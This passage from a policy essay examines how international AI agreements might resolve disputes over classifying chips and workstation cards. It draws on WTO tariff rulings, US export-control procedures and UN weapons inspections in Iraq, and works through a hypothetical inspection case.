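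The dispute over the printers was similar. An EU customs committee had decided that machines able to copy at least 12 pages a minute should count as photocopiers, which were subject to a duty. The panel held that scanning a page into data and printing it did not count as photocopying under the tariff.

The commitments covered later products because the words chosen in 1996 were broad enough to include them. The panel declined to rely on the agreement's stated aim of encouraging new technology. Conconi and Howse write at one point that the panel wanted the commitments interpreted dynamically, to keep up with technology, but the passages they quote support only this narrower reading.

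The same reasoning would help with AI hardware. An entry for "accelerators for training AI models" will probably cover devices that nobody has invented yet, while a list of product names will not. The reasoning also suggests that a phrase such as "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" covers a card sold for both offices and data centers, because the phrase does not include the word "only". WTO reasoning does not bind the officials who apply 3A090, but this is also the natural way to read their note.

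The case took almost 28 months. The first complaints date from 28 May 2008, according to USTR, the US trade representative's office. The EU blocked the first request for a panel, the WTO (2008) reported, and WTO members adopted the findings on 21 September 2010. The EU did not appeal and told the WTO that it would comply, according to the European Commission. An EU diplomat complained that litigation over a few products should not distract governments from negotiating a better list, according to AJOT's *EU accepts WTO ruling on technology goods*. This argument suited the EU, which had lost, but it was true that the panel could only interpret the old list.

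Calculating a missile's range required engineering expertise that trade lawyers lack, but that expertise would have been little help in deciding what "have" meant. A dispute about a chip may need both technical and legal experts, so the parties should first work out whether they disagree about the chip's properties or about the meaning of the list entry.

### Rulings before a sale

A company can avoid some disputes by asking for a ruling before it ships. In the United States, it can send BIS a classification request asking which list entry covers its product. BIS requires the company to propose an answer or explain the ambiguity that prevents it from doing so. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows a formal answer only after officials have reviewed a complete written application with supporting facts and documents.

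An advisory opinion can cover a particular buyer and use. BIS will advise whether the transaction needs a license and whether officials are likely to grant one, but it is not bound to issue the license. Because classification is a separate procedure, a company can learn how its product is classified without anyone assessing its customer. In the tubes case, the agencies mixed these two questions. BIS publishes advisory opinions, including several on the wording of individual entries, which other companies can use.

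Any such ruling is only as reliable as the information the applicant chooses to give officials. An advisory opinion on Bashir Ibrahim's flanges and pulleys would have assessed them as car parts. No rival government takes part in the process, so nobody with a reason to doubt the application can question it.

The government can also tell a company by letter that a particular product needs a license, without waiting for an application, as it did with Nvidia's H20. It had sent Nvidia a similar letter about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, some weeks before it published the first version of 3A090. A letter is quick and can cover a product that the list has missed. But it only adds a license requirement, without determining whether the product matches an entry, and other governments may never see the reasons.

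An international body could adopt the better parts of this system. A state planning to buy many cards of a borderline model could ask for a ruling first, and other members could have 30 days to submit contrary evidence. The ruling would cover every unmodified card of that model. A state could still convert the cards later, but there would be fewer disputes about how to classify the unmodified product.

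### What proposals for AI agreements provide

No international declaration list for AI hardware appears to exist yet. Entry 3A090 is a national export control and does not require other governments to report the chips they own. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) still treats international AI agreements as something governments may need in the future. It proposes export controls as a testing ground for the methods, which include checking shipping documents, inspecting data centers in person or by video, and estimating a chip's location from how quickly it answers a trusted server.

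Recent proposals go into much more detail about detecting violations than about settling disagreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists dispute resolution as a job for an agreement's institutions but covers only technical mechanisms. It says an agreement must specify which types of chip to track, but leaves consumer graphics cards for later research. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but it excludes the products most likely to cause a classification dispute.

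*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes measures that would give a panel evidence. Companies would document each transfer of chips and components along the supply chain, auditors would check inventories, and inspectors would visit chip factories and interview employees. Members could also share a list of controlled countries and require licenses from an international authority. A panel could use these records to trace a disputed shipment, so it would not have to guess the shipment's purpose from the chips alone.

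*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off AI hardware if the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance that the hardware is not being used for prohibited work. Inspectors or approved devices would then have to keep checking that it stays off.

This deals with the immediate danger even if nobody resolves the doubt. But the owner bears the whole burden, and a rival could try to idle valuable computers by raising suspicions that are hard to disprove. Someone would still have to decide whether a borderline card counts as AI hardware.

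### An imagined case: 20,000 workstation cards

Suppose a future agreement requires its members to declare every chip or card with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of 1,600 or more that is designed or marketed for data centers. The agreement separately bans unreported large training runs and lets members request an inspection if they suspect such a run.

State A has 20,000 undeclared cards, sold as workstation cards, each with a TPP of 4,700. State B's intelligence service says that they are for a secret training cluster. State B has reason to worry, because the cards can do as much arithmetic as several thousand leading data-center chips:

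20,000 × 4,700 = 94,000,000, and 94,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 5,900 H200s

But State B's claim is about end use. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that State A had to declare the cards.

**Measured performance.** The agreement's inspectors should count the cards and pick samples at random, and two laboratories should test them separately. UNMOVIC adopted similar rules for chemical and biological samples in Iraq. At least two outside laboratories analyzed each sample, Iraq received a portion, and UNMOVIC kept another for reference. Here, the laboratories would calculate each card's peak speed and check whether a buyer could remove the limits. If 1 percent of the cards were secretly faster than the rest, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one:

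1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Suppose every sample measures 4,700 and the maker has permanently disabled the unused circuits. The cards are below the threshold, but an owner could still push one over it by overclocking. Lawyers rather than the laboratories decide whether overclocking counts, and in this case the agreement follows 3A090 and uses the maker's highest published figure.

To settle a dispute over the cards' design, a small panel of hardware specialists and lawyers should compare them with gaming, workstation and data-center products. It should also ask the maker for its product plans and check how the company and its partners advertise the cards. Suppose the plans describe a card for engineering offices, and offices in many other countries have bought it. But inspectors find that a workshop has moved the chips from 2,000 of the cards onto slim, fanless boards that fit only servers. Those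 2,000 are now data-center cards with a TPP well above 1,600, so State A had to declare them but not the other 18,000.

**End use.** Before the inspection, State B should write down what it expects inspectors to find and what would count against its claim. Otherwise it could treat whatever they find as part of a cover story, as the CIA did with the rocket. A cluster of 18,000 cards would need about 2,250 servers with eight cards each, plus network switches and a large power supply. At 300 watts a card, the cards alone would use 5.4 megawatts. If State A wants the cards for engineers, it should have ordered thousands of desktop computers and be able to say who has them.

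The inspectors should ask for purchase orders, budgets and delivery records, and interview the people who placed the orders. A United Nations (2006) review of the Iraqi inspections ranks documents from the planning and running of weapons programs among the most reliable sources. Inspectors also learned much from foreign suppliers and bank records, which Iraq could not easily alter. In early 2003, a search of computers at one Iraqi site found files on the trading companies and foreign suppliers involved in supplying its missile parts.

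Suppose inspectors trace 11,000 cards to universities and engineering firms and confirm a sample of the deliveries. The remaining 7,000 are in a warehouse. State A says it will deliver them next year but cannot show any orders for them. The inspectors find no matching servers or switches.

| Question | Who answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cards reach 4,800? | Two laboratories | No |
| Did someone design or market them for data centers? | Hardware specialists and lawyers | Yes for 2,000, no for 18,000 |
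| What does State A want the 18,000 for? | Inspectors | Workstations for 11,000, unresolved for 7,000 |

The decision should be that State A broke its duty to declare 2,000 cards, whatever their intended use. There is no finding that it was building a training cluster. Under the agreement's inspection powers, the 7,000 cards stay under seal for up to 90 days, and State A can have them released sooner by showing where they are going. If inspectors have found nothing more after 90 days, they remove the seals but keep the cards on their inventory.

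The written decision should also record that orders and recipients are missing for 7,000 cards. If it only called the cards "unresolved", State A could describe them as cleared and State B as suspicious. A presumption like the one BIS applies to chip factories could settle who has to produce the missing orders.

### Trade secrets and spying

Chip makers would resist showing their designs to a panel that included foreign governments. But much of what the laboratories need is already in data sheets, and State B needs to know only whether the result is above the threshold. US law offers a partial model, since the Commerce Department keeps information from license applications confidential unless a senior official approves its release. Product plans and the details of firmware locks are more sensitive, so a maker could show them to a few named specialists on the agreement's staff. If it refused,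 the panel would have to judge the design from the card and its advertising, and might have to leave that question open as well.

The company that designed the cards may also be based in State B, the accusing state, whose government could press it to supply unhelpful figures. The laboratories should therefore be in other countries and measure the cards themselves.

Governments also worry that inspectors will spy on them. The UN review lists this among the likely reasons why Iraq withheld information, and the fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the Special Commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq. An agreement can keep State B's nationals off the inspection team and give the inspecting body ownership of all samples and data, as UNMOVIC did with its laboratory results. These terms reduce the risk of spying, but a state with something valuable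 to hide near the warehouse may still refuse the inspection.

### Intelligence that a government cannot share

State B may be unable to reveal how it learned about the cards, but it can usually still tell inspectors where to go and what to look for. About a dozen countries had given UNMOVIC information by the end of February 2003. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

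The panel should use such reports to direct inspections and give them no weight as evidence unless inspectors find something. Several governments gave UNMOVIC reasonably consistent reports of mobile biological weapons factories in Iraq, but UNMOVIC could not question the people behind them. The WMD Commission later found that the main source had made up his account.

A drawback of this rule is that the panel will record the matter as unresolved if inspectors fail to find a cluster, even if State B has excellent evidence of it. State B can still act on its secret evidence, for example by stopping its own exports to State A, but it cannot present that evidence as the panel's conclusion.

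### Delay

The missile panel met for two days, and the WTO case lasted more than two years. AI training would not wait for a procedure as slow as the WTO's. Suppose State A put all 20,000 cards to work at 40 percent of their peak speed, which is optimistic for cards without fast links. With a TPP of 4,700, each card can do about 294 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so in 90 days they would do:

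20,000 × 294 trillion × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. State A could therefore finish a substantial model long before a tribunal heard the arguments.

Temporary measures are better than rushed findings. UNMOVIC asked Iraq to stop flight tests while it studied the missiles, and inspectors tagged the missiles to keep track of them. Sealing idle cards is also cheap and easy to reverse. Switching off a working data center costs much more, so an inspecting body should demand stronger evidence first and set an early date for review. The laboratories can report their results within weeks, while lawyers and inspectors take longer over the remaining questions.

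### Powerful states

A government may also ignore a result it dislikes. Blix presented UNMOVIC's plans for further work to the Security Council on 19 March 2003, the day after its inspectors left Iraq, as he recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003). The invasion began within hours. A state also has little reason to obey a ruling if it expects the same punishment either way. Iraq had been destroying its missiles until the inspectors withdrew, but Saadi had warned that it would stop if the United States went to war without following the legal route, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

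The EU is also powerful, and it accepted its defeat over the monitors and printers. But the stakes were far lower, since the duties were worth an estimated €300 million a year. The EU also had an interest in preserving the WTO's rules, and its opponents could have asked the WTO for permission to retaliate with tariffs. Even that system weakened in December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Losing governments could then stall rulings by appealing them.

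An agreement on AI hardware could give its rulings some force by setting the consequences of noncompliance in advance. If State A refused to let inspectors see the warehouse, for example, the other members could suspend sales of listed chips to it until it let them in. This threat would be serious for a state that imports its chips but much weaker for one that makes its own.
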